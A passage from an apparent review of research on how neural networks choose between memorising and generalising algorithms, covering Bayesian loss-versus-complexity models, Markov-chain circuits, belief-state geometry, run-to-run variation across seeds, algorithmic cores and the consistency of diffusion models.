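In an example with two urns, A has 90% red balls and B has 20%, and the rest are blue. After red, red, blue, the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for urn A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for urn B. The memorising predictor therefore gives A a weight of 72% and red a probability of 70% on the next draw. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. Their predictions differ more for a new urn that is half red. After 50 red and 50 blue balls, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 50%, while the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on B and gives red a probability of 20%.

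The memorising predictor's assumptions are exactly right for sequences from the training urns, so no other predictor has a lower average loss on them. Two findings from 2023 show that networks large enough to memorise do not always do so, which means that loss is not the only factor in what they learn.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a task-diversity threshold in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on linear regression, where each task is a different set of coefficients and the prompt contains example inputs and outputs. With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks closely matched a predictor that had memorised those tasks, and they could not solve new ones. In small transformers, the threshold was about 2^11.5 tasks, or 2,900. Above it, the networks solved new tasks and learned much as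 they would have with an unlimited supply of training tasks.

The second finding is that generalisation can be transient. Singh and colleagues trained networks to classify items using labelled examples in the prompt. The networks first learned to copy the right label from the prompt, which also works for unfamiliar items, but lost this ability when training continued long enough.

### Weighing loss against complexity

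Wurgaft and colleagues explain both findings by treating training as a Bayesian choice between the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G. Let η be the logarithm of the odds in favour of M after N training steps. By Bayes' rule,

η = log [P(data | M) / P(data | G)] + log [P(M) / P(G)].

The first term measures how much better M explains the training data. A predictor's log-likelihood on a sequence is minus its loss, so if M's average loss is lower by ΔL(D), each sequence adds ΔL(D) to the term. For an ideal learner, the term would be NΔL(D) after N sequences. Gradient descent learns less from each sequence, so the derivation assumes that a network's loss approaches its final value as a power law, with a remaining gap of A/n^α after n steps. Summing this gap over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). This replaces N, so the first term becomes γN^(1−α)ΔL(D), where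 γ is a constant.

The second term is the prior, and here Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simplicity bias. They give each predictor Q a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is its Kolmogorov complexity and β adjusts how steeply the penalty rises. To estimate K(Q), they compress a short Python program for the predictor together with any data it needs. M has to store every urn, so its complexity grows with D, while G's stays the same. Writing ΔK(D)^β for the difference between the two penalties, K_M^β − K_G^β, multiplied by ln 2, gives

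η(N, D) = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

The last step turns η into a weight between 0 and 1, w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the network's predicted output is

w × (M's prediction) + (1 − w) × (G's prediction).

The two predictors count equally when η = 0, and M has 95% of the weight when η = 3. Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network should behave like G. The loss term grows with N, so M takes over eventually, at the step N* where the two terms are equal:

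N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose α = 0.5, which makes the exponent 2, and γΔL = 0.1. A complexity term of 10 gives N* = 100² = 10,000 steps, and a complexity term of 20 gives 200² = 40,000, so doubling the complexity term quadruples the time until memorising takes over. Extra tasks can also shrink ΔL, because a large enough collection of urns contains a close match for almost any mixture. If γΔL falls to 0.05 as the complexity term rises to 20, N* becomes 160,000.

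The two findings therefore have the same explanation under the formula. With a moderate number of tasks, the switch happens during training and generalisation fades. With many tasks, training ends before the switch, so the network seems to have passed a threshold.

One step in the derivation is loose because it treats γ as a constant after defining it as A divided by a predictor's own loss, which differs between the predictors and changes with D. The evidence for the formula therefore has to come from how well it fits.

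### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on urns, linear regression and a classification task. For each combination of network width, prompt length and task dimension, they trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and mapped how the networks' behaviour changed with D and N. They fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the points on each map and held out the rest. Over 72 maps, the formula's match with the networks' actual outputs was very close:

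| Setting | Measure | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.97 |
| Classification | Agreement with the network's outputs | 0.92 |
| Urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

Dropping any one of the three parameters made the fit worse. As the researchers widened the feedforward layers, the fitted β fell and the networks memorised more, as expected if the penalty on complexity is smaller in wider networks.

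The formula also implies that N* grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. Checking this took up to 2 million training steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. N* did grow faster than D, but the last two switches drifted away from the predicted curve because progress towards memorising had slowed. How far a network memorises also seems to depend on details of the learning rule. The urn runs used a learning rate that fell over time. With a constant rate, networks tended to stop partway between the two predictors, which the formula doesn't allow for. In one regression experiment, a falling rate helped when the rate had first risen for 500 steps, but not when it had risen for 5,000.

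The formula extrapolates from trained networks, since researchers have to train networks on part of the grid to fit its three parameters, and the held-out points come from the same grid. The researchers also supplied the two candidate predictors, so the formula can't reveal a third. It applies only after an early stage of training, during which the network resembles neither candidate. In three of the classification conditions, the estimated complexities gave a poor fit until the researchers multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five. They fitted and tested the formula on sequences from the training tasks, not on new tasks, where the two predictors differ most. The formula also describes only the network's outputs, not the steps that produce them.

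### Four algorithms and their circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for those steps in a slightly richer task. Their sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and a table of probabilities for moving between them. They fixed a set of chains before training and varied its size.

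A network can use two kinds of statistics here. In the sequence *abcabcab*, the letters *a* and *b* occur three times each and *c* occurs twice, so the letter frequencies say little about what comes next. The pairs say much more, since *c* followed both earlier *b*'s. A network can use either kind of statistic to predict the next state directly, or to recognise a chain from training and look up its stored table. That makes four algorithms, and Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit for each in a two-layer transformer:

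| Algorithm | Source of the prediction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Frequencies of states in the prompt | The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and a feedforward layer converts the average into a prediction |
| 2-Gen | States that followed earlier occurrences of the current state | An induction head, spread over both attention layers |
| 1-Mem | A stored chain, recognised from state frequencies | The same averaging as in 1-Gen, after which the feedforward layers combine the result with the current state |
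| 2-Mem | A stored chain, recognised from pairs | The first layer encodes each neighbouring pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the last feedforward layer decodes the average |

They traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the output changed. For 2-Mem, they also ran a causal test in which they inserted the averaged code from a sequence generated by chain B while the network was reading a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted the next state using B's table.

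In 2024, Core Francisco Park and colleagues had already mapped the order in which these algorithms appear. Every network starts with 1-Gen. If the training set has few chains, the network moves on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more chains, it switches abruptly to 2-Gen. The new work concerns what separates the regions of this map, its algorithmic phases.

To study the abrupt switch, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer whose early training they could calculate. Its induction head is controlled by two numbers, which set how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and how strongly the second layer attends to matches. These numbers are useful mainly in combination, so when both are near zero, increasing just one improves predictions very little. The calculation shows that small quirks in the data still cause training to increase both. For example,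 the next state in a random chain is slightly more likely than usual to be the one from two steps earlier, so training increases attention to the previous state.

The theory predicts that without this quirk the first number will grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The researchers confirmed this by replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence, which removed the quirk. The induction head was already known, but they calculated its timing instead of fitting it to data. They predicted that the wait for it grows with the sequence length N as N/log N, at least for networks that predict only the final state. Going from 256 to 1,024 states should make the wait a little over three times as long. The scaling held in the simplified network and in a more standard two-layer transformer, but not with more sophisticated learning rules and ways of encoding position.

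### A race and a bottleneck

Two thresholds, K₁* and K₂*, divide the map, where K is now the number of chains. The first, at about 94 chains, determines whether a network goes from 1-Gen to memorising or to 2-Gen. Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a competition between two circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising gets slower as chains are added. The circuit that improves the predictions first gains influence over the output, which weakens the training signal for the other.

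To test this, they slowed only the first layer's learning of attention to the previous state, which roughly doubled K₁*, although the architecture and data were unchanged. They also sped up memorisation by giving the last feedforward layer the identity of each sequence's chain, which raised K₁* tenfold. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on the seed. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between.

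Between the thresholds, 2-Gen appears first and 2-Mem later replaces it. The time until 2-Mem takes over rises steeply with the number of chains, K, roughly as 1/(K₂* − K)². Fitting that curve puts K₂* at about 7,000, beyond which the network should never memorise. The share of chains that networks memorise, extrapolated separately, reaches zero at about 5,000. Both numbers are extrapolations, and no finite run could show directly that a network will never memorise.

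The likely cause of the second threshold is a bottleneck in what the network can represent. In a simplified model of the 2-Mem circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding one to the encoder hardly changed it. The threshold also rose roughly exponentially with the size of the averaged code. It seems that the network still gives thousands of chains distinct codes but can't reliably turn each code back into its chain's table.

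Wurgaft and colleagues' Bayesian account and the race account agree on the broad pattern, and Gautam Reddy is an author of both. They disagree about what an intervention should do, and the race account better explains both the effect of the intervention and the differences between seeds. Slowing one circuit's learning moved the boundary, but it does not change the ideal predictors' losses or the length of their Python programs, so the Bayesian formula can fit the new boundary only by refitting its constants. The formula also gives every seed the same mixture of predictors at a given N and D, whereas the networks near 94 chains split into two groups.

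But a race between these particular circuits can't explain every case of transient generalisation either, because Wurgaft and colleagues found it on the urn task in one-layer transformers, where induction heads never form.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks always end up memorising if they train for long enough. Raventós and colleagues held that above their threshold, networks only move closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, relative to the distance between the two predictors, their networks kept moving slowly towards the memorising one, even with 512 tasks. Their formula implies that enough training always outweighs the penalty for the memorising predictor's complexity, unless ΔL vanishes. If Gibson and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, some networks can't memorise however long they train, and a forecaster needs to know the network's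 capacity as well as the length of training.

### Computing the activations from the data source

In all these experiments, researchers had candidate algorithms and asked which one a network used. Researchers can also start from the process that generates the data and calculate what an ideal predictor must keep track of. If the network predicts well, that information should be somewhere in its activations.

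Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated sequences with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move, but an observer sees only the tokens. One simple example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who starts with no information gives each of the three positions in the pattern a probability of one third. Suppose the first token is 1. It can't be the fixed 0, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely to have produced it as the random digit. So with probability ⅔ a random digit comes next, and with probability ⅓ a fixed 0. Those probabilities are the observer's belief state. In general, the update is

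b′ = bT(x) / (bT(x)·1),

where b lists the old probabilities, T(x) contains the chances of each move that emits token x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For a source called Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could compute this fractal without looking at any network. They then trained a transformer to predict the next token and used linear regression to map its 64 activations to the three probabilities in each belief. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

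Regression can find spurious patterns, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

A harder test used a source that repeats two random bits followed by their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. A network that stored only what it needed for its next output could merge these states. Distances between the trained network's activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The match required combining activations from all layers, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between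 beliefs. This fits the theory, which implies that the beliefs must be in the network but doesn't specify the layer.

Still, a regression is only a probe, not a causal test. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) went further in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, tracing the predicted computation to specific attention circuits.

The geometry also doesn't seem to be specific to transformers. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found it in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Networks with random weights did not have it. Some of the processes that generated the training data need infinitely many states as an ordinary hidden Markov model, but have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum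 theory. The trained networks, which run on ordinary computers, matched the compact description better than they matched a finite classical approximation.

The clearest numerical forecast comes from *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), which compared two descriptions of the same data source. The source was five independent processes run side by side, with their outputs merged into single tokens so that nothing in a token showed it had five parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state. A network that tracks all the combinations together needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracks each process separately needs 5 × 2 = 10. Both methods allow perfect prediction. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 expected if it had tracked the combinations.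 Larger networks, with ample room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes it slightly inaccurate to describe the parts separately. The networks still learned the separate description within a few hundred steps, and under heavier noise they later expanded into more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. This is direct evidence of an inductive bias towards separate parts, since the larger description gives a lower loss.

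The researchers made all these forecasts before inspecting the network, and they fitted almost nothing apart from the linear maps. However, the forecasts concern what a network represents and don't identify its algorithm, since different algorithms could update the same beliefs. They also require knowing the hidden states of the data source. The researchers knew these because they built the source, but nobody has such a description of ordinary text.

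### Why the months form a circle

For ordinary text, simple statistics can be enough to predict some of what a model learns, without a full description of the data. Researchers had already found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived both shapes from how often words occur near each other.

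Their proofs cover word embeddings, older and simpler models that give each word a single vector. Earlier work had shown that these vectors encode the strongest patterns in a table whose entry for words i and j is approximately

log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))],

which measures how much more often the two words occur together than chance would suggest. In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the table for the months is then nearly the same list, shifted by one place, and the strongest patterns in such a table are waves, for the same reason as in modular addition.

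If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the wave that repeats n times a year has a strength of

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ sets how quickly it falls off, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the once-a-year wave is about twice as strong as the twice-a-year wave. The two strongest coordinates, the sine and cosine of the yearly wave, therefore place the months on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve.

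The theory has a free parameter, σ. With only σ adjusted, the calculated shapes closely resemble those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model. Those shapes were known in advance, so the theory's new predictions are a better test. It predicts that plotting any two coordinates for the years against each other gives a particular looping curve, and that the squared error in reading off a year from the r strongest coordinates falls roughly as 1/r. Karkada and colleagues confirmed both predictions in the Wikipedia embeddings.

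They also tried to break the circle by deleting every co-occurrence of two months from the table. The circle remained, with the months in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", for example, and the order of the months can be recovered from enough such words. A forecaster who looked only at how the months occur with each other would have wrongly expected the circle to disappear.

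Large language models fit the theory, although its proofs don't cover them, and they also do things it doesn't address. A single vector for "May" has to represent both the month and the verb, but a language model can use the context to separate them. When the prompt makes the meaning clear, the model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. Clock and Pizza both use circles, so predicting the circle is not enough to predict how a model would work out which month comes five months after November.

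### From a table to an algorithm

One experiment links the amount of training data to the appearance of an algorithm in a recurrent network. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) used streaming parity, a task in which the network reads 0s and 1s and outputs after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Transformers fail to extend parity to longer inputs, but a recurrent network applies the same step to every digit, so it needs to store only "odd" or "even". After training on all sequences of up to ten digits, one such network was correct on sequences of 10,000.

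To follow how this ability developed, the researchers treated each distinct hidden state as a state of a simple machine. At first, the network gave every training sequence its own state, in effect building a branching lookup table. States then began to merge until every further digit led back to an existing state, and accuracy rose at all sequence lengths at the same time.

Their explanation relies on continuity. If two sequences have nearby hidden states and need the same answers from then on, moving the states closer together can be the quickest way to reduce the loss. By their calculation, two states merge only if the correct outputs agree after every continuation in the training data and

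C < N·G^(n−m).

N is the number of continuations, G (less than 1) reflects the size of the starting weights, m is the length of the shorter sequence, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Mergers should therefore need plenty of data, small starting weights and fairly long sequences.

All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output. This is weaker evidence for the theory than the number suggests, because a network has to treat merged sequences identically from then on, so a mismatched pair would have caused errors in training. Better evidence came when the researchers varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights and found a sharp boundary. On one side, networks fitted the training set but did no better than chance on sequences of 100 digits, while on the other they made no errors.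 The theory predicts such a boundary and the direction in which each factor moves it, but it can't predict the boundary's location without a value for C.

It also predicts that some redundant states will remain. Short sequences fail the length condition, so some states that could merge never do. The finished machine had many more states than the two it needed, and a standard procedure for removing duplicates reduced it to two. A forecast of "the two-state machine" would therefore have identified the correct function but not the correct program, at least if each redundant state counts as part of the program.

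Van Rossem and Saxe obtained similar results with other randomly generated machines as targets, and with tanh in place of ReLU. The theory applied less well to transformers. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns increased in number and then merged, much like the recurrent network's states, but the hidden activations did not merge in this way.

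## What recurs when training is repeated

Gibson and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their seeds on 94 Markov chains, and the networks split into two groups. Researchers can run the same kind of test elsewhere by keeping the architecture, data, objective and settings fixed, repeating the training with new seeds, and comparing the results. If the runs end in different programs, the fixed factors did not determine the program, and researchers could predict at most a probability for each outcome from them. If every run ends in the same program, those factors were sufficient to determine it, though researchers might still have to train a network to find out what the program is.

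### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, further trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

On new sentences like those used in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. A second test used sentences designed to expose a shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent in five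 of the test's six main categories and varied greatly only in the sixth, where a sentence reuses the words in a different arrangement and the shortcut fails.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data like the training data but behave differently on other data. This is the puzzle of the six labelled strings on a practical scale. The copies of BERT seem to differ in their weights as well as their answers. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies that relied on the shortcut and those that resisted it lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

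Small differences between runs are weaker evidence that the trained networks really differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21 points. About 7% of the variance therefore came from real differences between the runs, and the rest came from which questions happened to be in the test set. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so about 86% of the variance came from real differences. A range from 0% to 66% is much too wide to be explained by the choice of test questions.

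### Repeating the pretraining

The copies of BERT shared their pretraining, so they couldn't show how much varies when a language model is trained from scratch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten complete training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting weights and the way documents were combined into batches.

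Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, where the loss had spiked during training. Individual answers were less consistent. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between seeds was about κ = 0.5 at the end of training, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, two models would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Agreement was higher after the first thousand steps, at about 0.7, perhaps because models at that stage rely mostly on simple word frequencies.

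This disagreement doesn't show that the models use different algorithms, because small models often assign similar probabilities to competing answers, and a slight difference can change which one the model picks. Internal development was more uniform, with probes for grammar, names, sentiment and topics recovering about the same amount of information from each seed at about the same points in training.

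The components recur too, though the number of each varies. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), four small language models trained with different seeds all had a head that attends to the current token, at least one that attends to the previous token, and at least one induction head. Some runs had one head of a given kind and others had two. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also compares four seeds and finds that the large-scale organisation is very similar while the details differ. It would therefore be correct to predict that an induction head will form for each seed, but not that the number will always be the same.

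### Seeds that settle on different rules

Training runs that give different results often fall into distinct groups, each with its own rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "my dog does chase the cats that do run" into "does my dog chase the cats that do run?" A network can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb (a helper such as "does") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules work for every question in the training data. They produce different questions from "my dog who doesn't bark does run", where the first-auxiliary rule wrongly moves "doesn't" to the front.

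The researchers also trained the networks to copy statements, and varied which statements they used. When none of the statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't bark", the networks failed to learn the main-clause rule on all 50 seeds. When all of them did, the networks learned it on most seeds. With mixtures, the result depended on the seed. Every run that stabilised ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy on the questions that separate the rules, while other runs went back and forth between the two.

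The variety of sentences also mattered. With fewer than five distinct sentence structures among the copied statements, networks memorised the structures and did not generalise by either rule. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the main-clause rule. Runs were least stable at about 5 to 20 structures.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how the odds that a training run succeeds change with the size of the network. They trained 200 transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and labels on the digits, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained a single network at each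 size could easily mistake a change in the odds for a threshold at which the ability becomes possible. There was also a real threshold at a much smaller size, since networks with one layer never succeeded, however wide they were.

Larger networks don't always give more similar results across seeds. On the question task, with 90% of the copied statements favouring the main-clause rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks followed the main-clause rule for most seeds and the first-auxiliary rule for some.

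Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. Repeating the full pretraining would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output weights to random values 80 times. They then trained each of the resulting models further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most models failed to produce valid answers. At 10% the models split into two groups, and above 20% all of them learned the format. The distribution of the ordinary training loss across the models had a single smooth peak, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have revealed the split.

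*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) varied both the settings and the seed. It reports on 270 transformers trained to classify strings of brackets, 15 for each of 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay. A network could classify the training strings correctly by checking either that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones or that every bracket is properly nested. The two rules disagree on strings such as `)(`, which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested. Both rules can be written as C-RASP programs, so the theory of length generalisation doesn't predict which one a network will learn.

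Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either the nesting rule or the counting rule, depending on the settings and the seed. Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but made the nesting rule more common in networks with two. To predict this from the principle that weight decay favours the simpler rule, one would have had to know which rule is simpler at each depth.

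Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. This rule gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid strings in the training data, yet the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to override it only on familiar strings.

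Networks that followed the nesting rule also differed inside. Some had attention heads that picked out the places where a bracket closes too early. More had heads that switched between those places and the rest of the string, depending on how the string ended. Finding either kind of head on familiar strings was a good sign that the network would apply the rule to unfamiliar ones. But forcing all attention to be uniform made networks with the first kind of head worse at applying the rule and networks with the switching kind better. The switching heads predicted the rule while interfering with it, so a feature can reliably predict a network's behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it.

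### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that independently trained transformers share a small essential part, even when their weights have nothing visibly in common. To find this core, Schiffman records a layer's activations on many inputs in a matrix H. A second matrix, J, contains the sensitivity of each output to a small change in each activation. A standard decomposition of their product,

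HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ,

ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and how much that variation affects the output. The top few directions are the candidate core. It has to pass two causal tests: the network must stay accurate when only the core is left, and its accuracy must fall to about chance when only the core is deleted.

Schiffman then fits a linear map A that takes the core's coordinates at one step to those at the next, z(t+1) ≈ Az(t). The eigenvalues of A describe how it stretches, shrinks or rotates the coordinates. They are the same in any coordinate system, so they can be used to compare networks that store the same information in different places.

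In the simplest case, three one-layer transformers learned to predict a Markov chain with four states. Their weights were almost unrelated. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64 dimensions, and the cores lay at angles of 75° to 90° to one another. After a linear change of coordinates, however, the cores matched with a correlation of about 0.99, and the eigenvalues of A matched those of the chain's transition matrix.

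Much of this agreement would follow from accurate prediction alone. The next state depends only on the current one, so a network needs to distinguish just four states. Four points, measured from their average, span at most three dimensions, and any two such sets that span all three can be matched by a linear change of coordinates. A map fitted to such points would recover the chain's eigenvalues however the network computed the points. So the experiment confirms that the method works, but provides little evidence about whether the networks share an algorithm.

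Modular addition is a better test because a network could also memorise the table. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. When each network grokked, it formed a compact core, and the eigenvalues of its map for "add 1" moved onto the unit circle, so the map had become a set of rotations. Nanda and colleagues had to guess that the network used waves before they could check for them, but Schiffman's method found the rotations without that guess. The number of frequencies and their values differed between seeds. The rotations are compatible with both Clock and Pizza, so the three networks may have combined their inputs in different ways.

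The cores also changed after the networks had learned the task. With ten times as much training, they grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. They stayed compact if Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking. Weight decay can make the solution more elaborate because it penalizes squared weights. If two frequencies help equally, using one at strength 1 gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while using both at strength ½ gives ¼ + ¼ = ½. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network spreads its computation over every available frequency. The same reasoning implies that the delay before grokking should be inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, an exponent of −1, and the measured exponent was −0.95. Someone forecasting the number of frequencies would thus need to know how long training will continue, as well as the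 architecture and data.

Schiffman also looked for cores in six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. These models differ in architecture and training data, so agreement between them is more surprising than agreement between seeds. In each model, a single direction in a late layer controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. When Schiffman reversed that direction for the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 51% to 1% and that of "are" rose from 6% to 75%. Prompts' positions along these directions were correlated across model families, with coefficients between 0.62 and 0.94.

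A model that gets verbs right has to represent the subject's number somewhere, and a shared direction doesn't show that the models find the subject in the same way. Schiffman's other language task gives more evidence about the algorithm. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to identify the repeated name and choose the other one. The experiment located one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence, and fitted a linear map from the first to the second. When the first core of one model was altered, a map taken from another model predicted, after alignment, an average of 60% of the change in the second core, compared with 77% for the model's own map. This is good evidence that the link between the two steps is similar across models, but it doesn't show how each step works.

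### Image generators that agree

Separately trained diffusion models, which generate images, match one another far more closely than language models do. In training, the network receives images with random noise added and learns to recover the originals. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. If no more randomness is added along the way, the starting noise completely determines the image.

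*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports that copies of one diffusion model, trained independently on CIFAR-10, produce almost indistinguishable images from the same noise. Separately trained image generators of older kinds usually produce unrelated images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, found similar agreement across seven models with different architectures and training methods. Even for the least similar pair, about 70% of the images were close matches according to a copy-detection network.

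Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two networks on sets of images with no overlap. Once the sets were large enough, the networks learned almost the same function and generated images unlike any in the training data, so copying from the training set can't explain the similarity.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, traced much of the agreement to two simple statistics of the data, the average image μ and the covariance Σ, which records how pixels vary together. The best linear noise remover for a noisy image x is

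D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Along a direction in which the images have variance λ, the formula keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the deviation from the average. With σ² = 1, it keeps 90% if λ = 9 but only 9% if λ = 0.1, so broad features survive and fine detail disappears.

Wang and colleagues trained two architectures on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. All four networks produced similar pictures from the same noise, and these resembled the pictures from the linear formula, which requires no neural network. When the researchers divided the data so that the two halves had different averages or variances, the networks agreed much less. The formula comes close to predicting what a network will output for a given input from the data alone, but the prediction is rough because real networks also use finer statistics. Images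 closer to the linear prediction were only slightly more consistent between networks, with a correlation of 0.24.

Many diffusion models also add fresh noise at every step. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that the average similarity between images from these models is 0.91 when the added noise is the same and 0.02 when it is different. Images generated from different starting noise still had a similarity of 0.89 when the added noise was the same.

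Language models and diffusion models may differ here because of the inputs researchers test them on. A diffusion model trains on images at every level of noise, which covers the inputs it receives when generating pictures, and the objective has a single best answer for each of those inputs. By contrast, the language models' training data hardly constrained how they should treat sentences like the word-swapped ones. One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. They used the same diffusion models to fill in missing parts of images, which the models had not been trained to do. Convolutional networks still agreed with each other, and so did transformers, but agreement between the two kinds was much lower. They suggest that the task gives the networks inputs unlike those in training.

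The agreement also concerns only the function. Nobody has shown that a convolutional network and a transformer remove noise by the same steps.

### Do all good models see the same world?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that the better a language model was, the more closely its arrangement of captions matched vision models' arrangement of the corresponding pictures. If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster could predict much of a capable model's representation from the structure of the world, without knowing the model's architecture. The circle of months, which Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics, would be one small example.

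Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of the inputs, including the distances between them. Even for two unrelated networks, these scores rise with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This raises the scores of deep networks, which have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

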